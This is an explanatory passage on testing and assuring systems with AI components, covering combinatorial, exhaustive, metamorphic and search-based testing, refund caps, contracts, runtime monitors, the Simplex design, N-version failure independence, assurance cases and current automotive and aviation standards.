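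In a set of slides, Kuhn describes a system with 34 switches, which has 2^34, or about 1.7 × 10^10, possible settings. He says that 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 do so for any four. These figures are plausible. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight ways to set them, which makes 47,872 combinations to cover. Thirty-three tests cover 33 × 5,984 = 197,472 combinations, counting repeats, or about four times that number. Kuhn's figures are also consistent with those from NIST's own software, which needs 30 tests to cover any three of 25 switches and 74 to cover any four.

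Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) say in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that combinatorial testing can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. The evidence is good for conventional software, but much of it comes from failures that people noticed. A failure that requires ten on/off switches to be in particular positions would occur in only 1 of every 1,024 random settings, so many systems might have such failures that nobody has traced.

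A team can apply the method to the conditions in which an AI component operates. Suppose the shop describes its emails by ten factors, such as language, product and reason for complaint, with four values each. That makes 4^10, or about a million, combinations. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 30 tests cover every pair of values, 151 cover every trio and 657 cover every combination of four. Someone has to write an email for each test, but staff could judge 151 answers in two and a half hours.

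However, many different emails can fit the same row. A correct answer to one Spanish email about a late kettle doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next, because the wording may affect the answer and is not one of the ten factors.

A team can also check training data for missing combinations. Kuhn and colleagues analyse a set of four tests with four on/off factors, and the same set could describe a collection of driving photographs:

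| Night | Rain | Country road | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each factor takes both values, but only 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values appear. Every photograph taken at night shows a cyclist, so a network could learn to report a cyclist whenever it is dark. Ten thousand more photographs of the same four kinds would not correct this.

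Combinatorial testing works poorly on raw pixels because each pixel can take too many values. The number of tests grows roughly as v^t × log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of factors combined. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors, but recommends keeping the number of values per factor under about ten. If each pixel can take 256 values, covering every combination of values for every pair of pixels requires at least 256^2 = 65,536 images, and nearly all of them would look like noise.

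Even those images would miss many errors, because a network's mistake can depend on many pixels at once. In the earlier example of a model that adds up 784 weighted pixels, changing every pixel by 0.02 moved the score by 0.784, while changing only six pixels by that amount moves it by 0.006.

Prose is harder to cover because, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, testing every pair of tokens in just two positions takes at least 4 × 10^10 emails. A single "not" can also reverse the meaning of a long sentence.

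### Small inputs

Bounded exhaustive testing runs the software on every valid input up to a certain size. It assumes that most faults show up in at least one small input, which the computer scientist Daniel Jackson called the small scope hypothesis.

In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues tried this on Galileo, a program NASA used to estimate the reliability of complex systems. Its input is a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine to make the whole system fail. For an oracle, the researchers used a second program they had written directly from a formal specification. It was too slow for large trees, but they needed it only for small ones.

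Their first attempt stalled at trees with three events because the software that generated the trees ran out of memory. They then had the software generate trees with general gates, and used a simple script to replace each general gate with every specific type it could stand for. This let them test every tree with up to five events and no additional constraints, about 250,000 trees, in roughly a week.

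Testing revealed eight faults in Galileo, plus three in the specification and three in the oracle. In one fault tree, a system had a working part and two spares, and the failure of the working part also disabled the second spare. The first spare should have taken over, but Galileo treated the whole system as failed. The resulting estimate was too pessimistic but not obviously wrong, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the error.

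A fault in the specification was harder to trace. Galileo had two methods of calculation that were supposed to agree, but they gave different answers for a simple tree. The researchers blamed the one that didn't match the oracle. But the published proof that the methods agree held only when the parts were unlikely to fail, and everyone had forgotten this condition. Both the oracle and the method that matched it should have given no answer for this tree.

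Testing every input also requires a generator that produces them all. An early version of the generator left out some valid trees because of a programming mistake. The researchers could catch such errors by calculating how many trees there should be and comparing that with the number generated.

Exhaustive testing was impractical beyond five events. The oracle took two minutes on a tree with six events, so testing all six-event trees would have taken 355 years, which implies about 93 million trees. Earlier work had already found complications that arise only with 15 or more events. Coppit and colleagues conclude that they could not claim to have found all the significant faults or quantify Galileo's reliability.

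The refund service's host program suits this method well. The earlier stub tests, which ran every answer the model can give about one order, were a simple case of it. Also running every sequence of two answers would take about 17 hours and would catch the double refund on the kettle if the oracle checks total refunds.

Testing every short email doesn't suit the language model. There are 200,000 possible emails of one token and 4 × 10^10 of two tokens. At one email per second, testing all the two-token emails would take more than 1,200 years. Short emails also don't represent long ones well, since a model may go wrong because an email is long or contradicts itself.

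### Relations between answers

Metamorphic testing compares a component's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. It relies on the tester knowing a change to the input that should leave the output the same or alter it in a predictable way.

Suppose a customer writes, "The lid of my kettle was cracked when it arrived. Please refund me," and the model chooses a full refund of $40. The tester rewrites this as "I'd like my money back, as my kettle came with a cracked lid." If the model now chooses a partial refund of $20, at least one answer is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Other tests change the input in a way that should change the answer. For example, if the price of the kettle in the order rises from $40 to $80, a full refund should double.

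The main advantage is that it saves staff time. If software rewords 10,000 emails and the model's answer changes for 3 per cent of them, staff have to look at only 300 pairs. At a minute each, checking the pairs takes five hours, while labelling every email would take 167.

Passing a rewording test is only weak evidence that the refund is right, though. A model that offers $20 for every cracked kettle will pass every such test, even if $20 is the wrong amount. A failure can also be a false alarm. A rewording that turns "leaks a bit" into "leaks" may justify a different refund, and random sampling can change the answer even when the email stays the same. If a model chooses "partial refund" 95 per cent of the time and "replacement" otherwise, two runs on the same email will differ 9.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The tester should therefore also send the original email twice, and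 check whether rewording causes more disagreement than repetition does.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Steven Cho, Stefano Ruberto and Valerio Terragni collected 191 relations from earlier research. They applied 36 of them to three language models in about 560,000 tests and exposed many inconsistent answers. Labelling that many inputs at a minute each would have taken more than 9,000 hours. But they tested the models on standard language tasks, so their results don't show how many faults the method would find in a complete application such as the refund service.

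Property-based testing is a similar method that suits the host program. The tester states a rule that must always hold, such as "total refunds never exceed the price", and software generates random orders and model answers to try to break it. When the software finds a case that breaks the rule, it usually removes parts of the case for as long as the failure persists. A failure that first appeared after 30 emails may turn out to need only two, which makes the cause much easier to see.

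### Searching for failures

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Modern fuzzers usually save any input that reaches new code and make further changes to it. This assumes that there is some visible sign when an input gets closer to a fault.

Suppose a fault appears only when a customer enters the discount code KETTLE, and the program checks the code one letter at a time. Random six-letter strings would match about once in 309 million tries (26^6). A fuzzer that changes one random letter at a time and saves each string that passes one more check needs about 156 tries per letter (6 × 26), or fewer than 1,000 in total.

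Nearly every input to a neural network runs the same code, so code coverage rarely shows whether a test triggers new behavior. *TensorFuzz* (2018) instead compares the values computed inside the network, and saves an input if its values are far enough from those of every earlier input. Marijan and Gotlieb report that this did better than random testing, but new internal values are only a rough guide to errors.

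Falsification chooses new tests based on how close the system came to breaking a requirement in earlier ones, when that can be measured. Suppose a car takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second, the car stops about 9 metres short of the pedestrian. At 17, it stops about 2 metres short. Both tests pass, but the margin shrinks as speed rises, so the next test uses a higher speed. At 18 metres per second, the car hits the pedestrian. An optimiser runs the same kind of search in a simulator, varying many things at once, such as the weather, the pedestrian's path and the positions of parked cars.

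Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested an industrial vision-based driving system in this way in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018). They started with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far. They then used decision trees to learn which ranges of conditions tended to produce failures, and focused the search on those ranges. The combined method found 78 per cent more distinct critical scenarios than the evolutionary search alone.

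This works only if the margin changes gradually. A refund label is either right or wrong, so it gives an optimiser no way to rank correctly handled emails by how close they are to failure. If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can use the gap between the two most likely labels as a margin. Failures found in a simulator also need checking, because a real camera may never record such a scene. Marijan and Gotlieb note that researchers have criticised the altered road images from one early tool as too unrealistic.

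### What the methods find for the same effort

The clearest comparison is between covering arrays and random tests. The table shows results from Kuhn and colleagues.

| Factors | Values each | Factors combined | Tests in covering array | Share covered by as many random tests | Random tests needed to cover all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 92% | 61 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 151 | 90% | 914 |
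| 10 | 10 | 2 | 172 | 82% | 808 |
| 25 | 2 | 4 | 74 | 99% | 174 |

NIST's software needs 20 tests in the top row, although an array of 13 exists, because finding the smallest array is a hard problem.

Random tests do nearly as well as covering arrays, which are sets of tests designed to cover every combination of values for any group of a given number of factors, when there are many factors with two values each. They fall behind when factors have more values or when a program has several faults. If random tests cover 99 per cent of combinations, they have a 99 per cent chance of catching a single fault but only an 82 per cent chance of catching all of 20 independent faults (0.99^20). Random tests can do better on combinations larger than those the array was designed to cover. In one example, an array designed to cover every pair fully covered 43 per cent of the groups of four factors, while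 the same number of random tests covered 50 per cent. Earlier experiments that counted failures gave conflicting results, though most favoured covering arrays.

Bounded exhaustive testing has a similar record. Coppit and colleagues cite a study in which researchers planted faults in programs that manage data structures. In most cases, the small inputs used in bounded exhaustive testing caught more of the faults than an equal number of larger, random inputs.

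For neural networks, searching directly for errors works better than trying to increase coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison on a larger network and more detailed images, and confirmed that methods that follow the slope of the network's error find more defects than methods that try to activate new units.

People also find more bugs when they have a method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced CheckList, a set of templates for testing language software that includes many metamorphic tests. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. The models tested were far weaker than current ones, so the number of bugs would differ today, but working through a list of abilities may well still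 help.

None of these studies compares all the methods on one AI application, so a team has to choose mainly by judging which method's assumption fits each part of its system.

### When a search finds nothing

If 2,995 random emails all pass, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. A million simulations chosen by an optimiser don't justify a similar claim, even if they all pass. The optimiser may have chosen mostly pedestrians in daylight, because the early margins were smallest there, and very few cyclists at night.

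When a search finds no fault, the result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any fault that existed. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a controller has a dangerous fault. If the search would find such a fault 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 17 per cent. If it would find the fault 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 per cent.

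Engineers can estimate a search's success rate by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Marijan and Gotlieb warn that planted faults in neural networks may not resemble real ones. A search that finds 19 of 20 deliberately damaged networks may still miss a fault that came from the training data.

A search is still better when an attacker will choose the inputs, or when the team wants to find faults to fix before release. But the team has to count the tests from a search separately from the random ones. If the shop tests 2,000 emails chosen at random and 1,000 chosen by a tester, and all 3,000 pass, only the random ones count towards the bound, so it is about 1 in 670 instead of 1 in 1,000.

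## How to limit what an untested case can do

However the shop chooses its tests, customers will send emails that nobody tried, and the model will get some of them wrong. The shop can still decide in advance how much a wrong answer can cost. Although engineers can't prove that the model always chooses the right refund, they can prove that the shop never loses more than a stated sum, whatever the model returns, because that limit depends only on conventional code.

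The earlier cap limited each payment to the price, which let one customer collect $60 on a $40 kettle. To prevent this, the host program can keep a running total r of the refunds on each order, starting at 0. When the model returns an amount a for an order with price p, the program pays the smaller of a and p − r. Each payment is at most p − r, so the new total is at most r + (p − r) = p. The total never exceeds the price, whatever answers the model returns, including answers that an attacker has provoked.

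The same argument works for a limit of $100 per customer in any 30 days, with larger amounts going to staff. The argument assumes that the program handles one email at a time. If both members of a couple email about the same kettle, and two copies of the program read r = 0 before either records a payment, the shop pays twice. The program therefore has to read the total, pay and update the total as one indivisible step. The shop should also count a replacement kettle as $40, or the model can give away goods without limit.

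Someone with 1,000 customer accounts, each with enough past orders, could still collect $100,000 in a month. A further limit of $2,000 a day for the whole service would reduce this to $60,000, but an attacker who used up the limit each morning would leave honest customers waiting for staff.

None of these limits stops wrong refunds below the cap. At 100 emails a day, a model that overpays by $20 on 2 per cent of them costs the shop $14,600 a year. The cap also doesn't help customers whose fair claims the model refuses.

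### Contracts

A contract specifies what a component may receive and what it must return. Programmers can often prove that a conventional function satisfies its contract. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so the host program has to check the model's input and output against the contract on every call.

For the refund service, the input side of the contract might require that the order exists, that the email is in a language the team has tested, and that the prompt lists every earlier refund on the order. The last condition would have caught the missing information that led to the $60 refund. For a $40 kettle, the output side allows only the 43 sensible combinations of label and amount. If either check fails, the case goes to staff. Only those 43 answers can reach the payment code, so any proof about that code can assume it receives one of them.

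Contracts cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells a case from semiconductor manufacturing. An engineer changed data that his component collected for its own use, and other teams complained because their software had come to depend on that data.

### Output formats and permissions

The host program can prevent badly formed answers instead of catching them afterwards. Before it picks each token, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the model gives 60 per cent to a word that begins an apology, 30 per cent to "refusal" and 10 per cent to "partial refund". Ruling out the apology raises "refusal" to 75 per cent and "partial refund" to 25 per cent.

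Every answer now fits the format but may not make sense. For example, the model may have begun to apologise because the email was blank, and the restriction turns that apology into a probable refusal. A careful programmer would also record how much probability the restriction removed and send the case to staff when the share is as high as 60 per cent.

Permissions limit what the AI component can reach. The shop can give the program a credential that lets it open only the current customer's orders and send money only to the card that the customer used. If an email then causes the model to request a neighbour's address, the database rejects the request and returns an error message. An instruction in the prompt not to open other customers' orders does not enforce this limit, because the model may fail to follow it.

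Two permissions that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, a program that can both read staff notes and send emails can leak the notes. Ten tools make only 45 pairs, so a team can review them all. The team can also withdraw the permission to send emails once the program has read something private.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a component's inputs or outputs while the system is in use, and can block them or switch to a fallback. The contract check is a simple monitor. A more complex one might use a second model to check whether the refund suits the email.

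Suppose the refund model is wrong once in 1,000 times and the monitor misses 5 per cent of its errors. Then 5 in every 100,000 answers (0.001 × 0.05) are wrong and get through. This holds only if the monitor misses 5 per cent of the errors the model really makes. If the team measured the miss rate with planted errors, such as a $300 refund on a $40 kettle, the rate may be far higher for emails that confuse the model. If those emails cause nearly all the model's errors, and the monitor misses 60 per cent of those errors, about 60 in every 100,000 answers are wrong and get through, 12 times as many.

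The monitor can also raise false alarms. In 100,000 emails, it would catch 95 of the model's 100 errors at the 5 per cent miss rate. If it also flags 1 per cent of the correct answers, it raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. Staff may then start to dismiss alarms without reading them. Uber faced a similar problem and responded with the one-second delay before braking.

### The Simplex design

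A monitor on a machine that moves needs a safe fallback and must switch to it early enough. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design for this purpose in the 1990s. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by, and a short piece of code determines when to switch to it.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/14, or about 28.6 metres, to stop. The code must hand over before the gap shrinks to that distance, because it checks the gap only every 0.1 seconds and the network might accelerate the car between checks. If the car accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, it would cover 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 29.4 metres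 to stop. The code must therefore hand over when the gap falls below about 31.5 metres. If it checked only once a second, the threshold would be about 59 metres.

The car can still stop after the next check, whatever command the network gives. The proof uses no facts about the network, so it holds for a network of any size. In ordinary driving, the network slows the car long before the limit, so passengers rarely feel the simple controller's hard braking.

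The proof assumes that the brakes and the sensors work as described. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the same rule could let it hit the obstacle at about 13 metres per second.

### Proving that a network stays inside a safe envelope

The Simplex check runs while the car is moving. Engineers can sometimes prove beforehand that the network will never give a command that such a check would reject. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), call their method VerSAILLE. It has four steps:

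1. Engineers describe a control envelope, the set of commands that are acceptable in each state. In their example of a car following another, full braking is always acceptable, while other commands are acceptable only under stated conditions. The engineers prove that a controller that stays within the envelope never causes a crash, however long it runs.
2. An existing method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that takes the current distance and speed and decides whether a new acceleration is acceptable.
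3. A network verifier searches the states covered by the safety proof for one in which the network's command breaks the formula.
4. If no such state exists, the network inherits the envelope's safety proof.

The third step checks only one decision at a time, but the conclusion covers a drive of any length because, as with a loop invariant, each acceptable command leads to another state that the proof covers. By contrast, the competition proof about following a braking car covered only five seconds. Teuber and colleagues found that the best existing tools for analysing a network together with the machine it controls could not give guarantees for unlimited time, because their approximation errors were too large.

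Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers handle only linear conditions. The researchers therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which divides the problem into linear pieces and runs an exact check wherever the linear approximation is inconclusive. When a network fails, Mosaic can list every region of states where it fails. Engineers can use the list to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback should take over.

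They tried the method on adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty and the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. For networks that advise pilots on climbing and descending, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped all the failures in others. Each proof holds only to the extent that its model matches the real world. The cruise-control model, for example, assumes that the car in front never changes speed.

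These proofs also treat numbers as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025), by Teuber, Debasmita Lohar and Bernhard Beckert, extends the approach to allow for bounded errors in sensing, arithmetic and the machine's response to commands. Controllers that work from camera images remain much harder to verify. In *Abstractions for Scalable Verification of AI-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Prabhakar still describes scale as a key challenge and proposes using simplified networks and "interval images", each of which represents a set of images.

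### Guarding the model or assuring it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers should trust AI components as little as possible. Critical systems traditionally depend on engineers knowing how each important part works, but nobody knows how a large trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the model with simpler parts, some of them conventional and thoroughly verified, so that no single failure causes an accident.

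Bloomfield and Rushby go further in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. They argue that a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, so further training and better prompts will always leave some. They want regulators to judge the deployed system instead of the model alone, and to require or reward external monitoring and fail-safe designs in risky uses.

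Other engineers think that assurance has to reach the AI component itself. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, study an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A network with more than two million parameters estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and conventional code steers accordingly. If the wheel is three metres left of the centreline and the network's estimate is zero, the code steers straight ahead, and a monitor that checks only the steering will not detect the error.

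Asaadi and colleagues therefore estimate how large the network's errors are and how uncertain that estimate is. They connect these figures to claims about the whole aircraft, such as the claim that it will not leave the runway. They also suggest using the figures during operation to decide when to switch to a fallback.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may itself need AI, particularly for perception and language, and then someone has to assure the guard. The choice depends mostly on whether a short piece of code can recognise a dangerous output. It can for the refund cap, so the shop can limit its losses without any evidence about the model. The shop still needs that evidence to know whether customers get fair answers, since even a useless service that sent every email to staff would satisfy any guard.

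### Errors with no simple check

A limit on where a drone can fly is easy to enforce, because a few lines of code can compare its satellite position with a map of the permitted area. No code that simple can check whether a camera image shows a pedestrian.

Engineers can sometimes build a guard that uses radar to detect whether anything is in the car's path, which is easier than recognising what the object is. In Tempe, radar detected the woman at about 110 metres, while the system's labels for her kept changing until the crash. But radar also returns echoes from bridges and road signs, so a guard that braked for every echo would brake constantly. To filter out the harmless echoes, the guard would again have to recognise objects.

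The fallback can be dangerous too. Shaw describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor, an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. If a fault occurred, the program had to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the term to mean settings such as the position of a valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

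Some systems have a state that is nearly always safe. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected the slat and flap control, and the crew could still land by other procedures. A driverless car has no such state, since stopping is safe in a car park but dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway.

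### When the guard and the model fail together

Both of those systems depend on two programs rarely making the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had tested heavily.

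Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

Some of the programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

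By the published counts, an average version failed on about 702 of the million tests. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13, compared with about 0.4 if failures were independent. So when one version failed, another had a 1.8 per cent chance of failing too, about 26 times its usual rate. A guard that compared two versions would still have exposed at least 98 per cent of an average version's failures. Knight and Leveson likewise concluded that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study with statements that Knight and Leveson call inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

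*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages. According to Shape of Code, two or more versions failed together on 426 inputs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust, compared with 6, 57 and 6 expected if failures were independent. The nearly identical totals suggest, but do not alone prove, that the agents misread the same part of the specification. The experiment tested conventional programs that AI had written, and a model that judges another model's answers may behave differently. The results are still a reason to doubt that a guard from a different vendor will fail independently of the model it checks.

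A team also cannot easily establish independence by testing. Suppose the shop wants fewer than 1 in 100,000 wrong answers to get past the monitor. Testing the model and monitor together takes about 300,000 emails without an undetected error. If the monitor misses at most 5 per cent of errors, the model needs an error rate of only 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 emails to show. But to show that the monitor misses at most 5 per cent, the team has to see it catch 59 real errors in a row. A model that errs once in 5,000 emails takes about 295,000 emails to produce that many, almost as many as testing the two together.

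In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that critical systems require failure rates so low that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent. A guard reduces the need for testing when engineers can prove what it blocks, as with the refund cap. If they can only estimate its miss rate statistically, they have to test it on the kinds of errors the model actually makes.

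### How much assurance a use needs

Shaw argues that engineers should aim for "sufficient correctness" and decide for each use how much confidence each property needs. That depends mostly on how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. If staff approve every refund, they can catch a wrong label before the shop loses money. If the shop later drops the approval step and lets the model handle $5,000 orders, the old evidence is no longer enough, even if the model hasn't changed.

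Testing enough to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 takes staff 45 more hours, which costs $1,350 at $30 an hour. Suppose the longer test leads the shop to replace a model that errs once in 100 emails with one that errs once in 1,000, and each error costs $20. The shop then saves $18 a day and recovers the cost of the extra testing in 75 days. If the provider changes the model every month, the extra testing doesn't pay for itself.

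Shaw proposes recording each piece of evidence with its source and credibility, so that a measured error rate doesn't carry the same weight as a supplier's estimate. She also calls for a catalogue that compares assurance methods by cost, coverage and rigour. No such catalogue exists yet, so the choice of method still depends heavily on the engineers' judgement.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose basing the US Defense Department's approval of AI systems on such cases. Most deterministic programs, like AI systems, cannot be tested under every condition, although they present this as a difference between the two. They argue more convincingly that a system can pass separate safety, security and performance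 reviews and still have a weakness that none of them covers.

The case has the form of a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend that the lower claims should logically imply the one above wherever possible, because this forces hidden assumptions into the open. They also want engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Part of a case for the refund service might look like this:

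| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed its price | Proof of the cap | Other code can also pay customers |
| Every payment goes through the cap | Review of permissions in the payment system | The program stores a manager's password |
| The model errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 emails | 2,995 random emails, all answered correctly | Gift-card emails become far more common in January |
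| Current emails resemble the test emails | Weekly counts by language, product and complaint | A new kind of complaint fits none of the categories |

The proof in the first row is sound only if the claim in the second is true. The test result in the third row stays relevant only while the monitoring in the fourth finds no important change.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe is (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c)), where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a team claims that its monitor works because it raised no alarms in a week of 700 emails. If the model errs once in 1,000 emails, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of errors and raises no false alarms would stay silent all week with probability 0.51, while a broken monitor would certainly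 stay silent. The measure is (0.51 − 1)/(0.51 + 1), or about −0.32, so the quiet week counts slightly against the claim. The team would learn far more by planting 20 errors. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of exact figures.

### What current rules require

Standards for cars and aircraft do not require exhaustive testing of AI components. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in a road vehicle when nothing has broken, as with the Tempe car, which recorded no system failures. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers change the design to deal with known hazards, search for unknown ones, and have to show that the remaining risk meets criteria they set in advance.

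ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less settled than a full ISO standard. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the quality of its data, testing, and monitoring after release. Developers who follow it are expected to combine the evidence in an assurance argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the model will perform on inputs outside its training data. They also have to test how much the model's answers change when the inputs change slightly. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA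 2025-07, to turn this approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.
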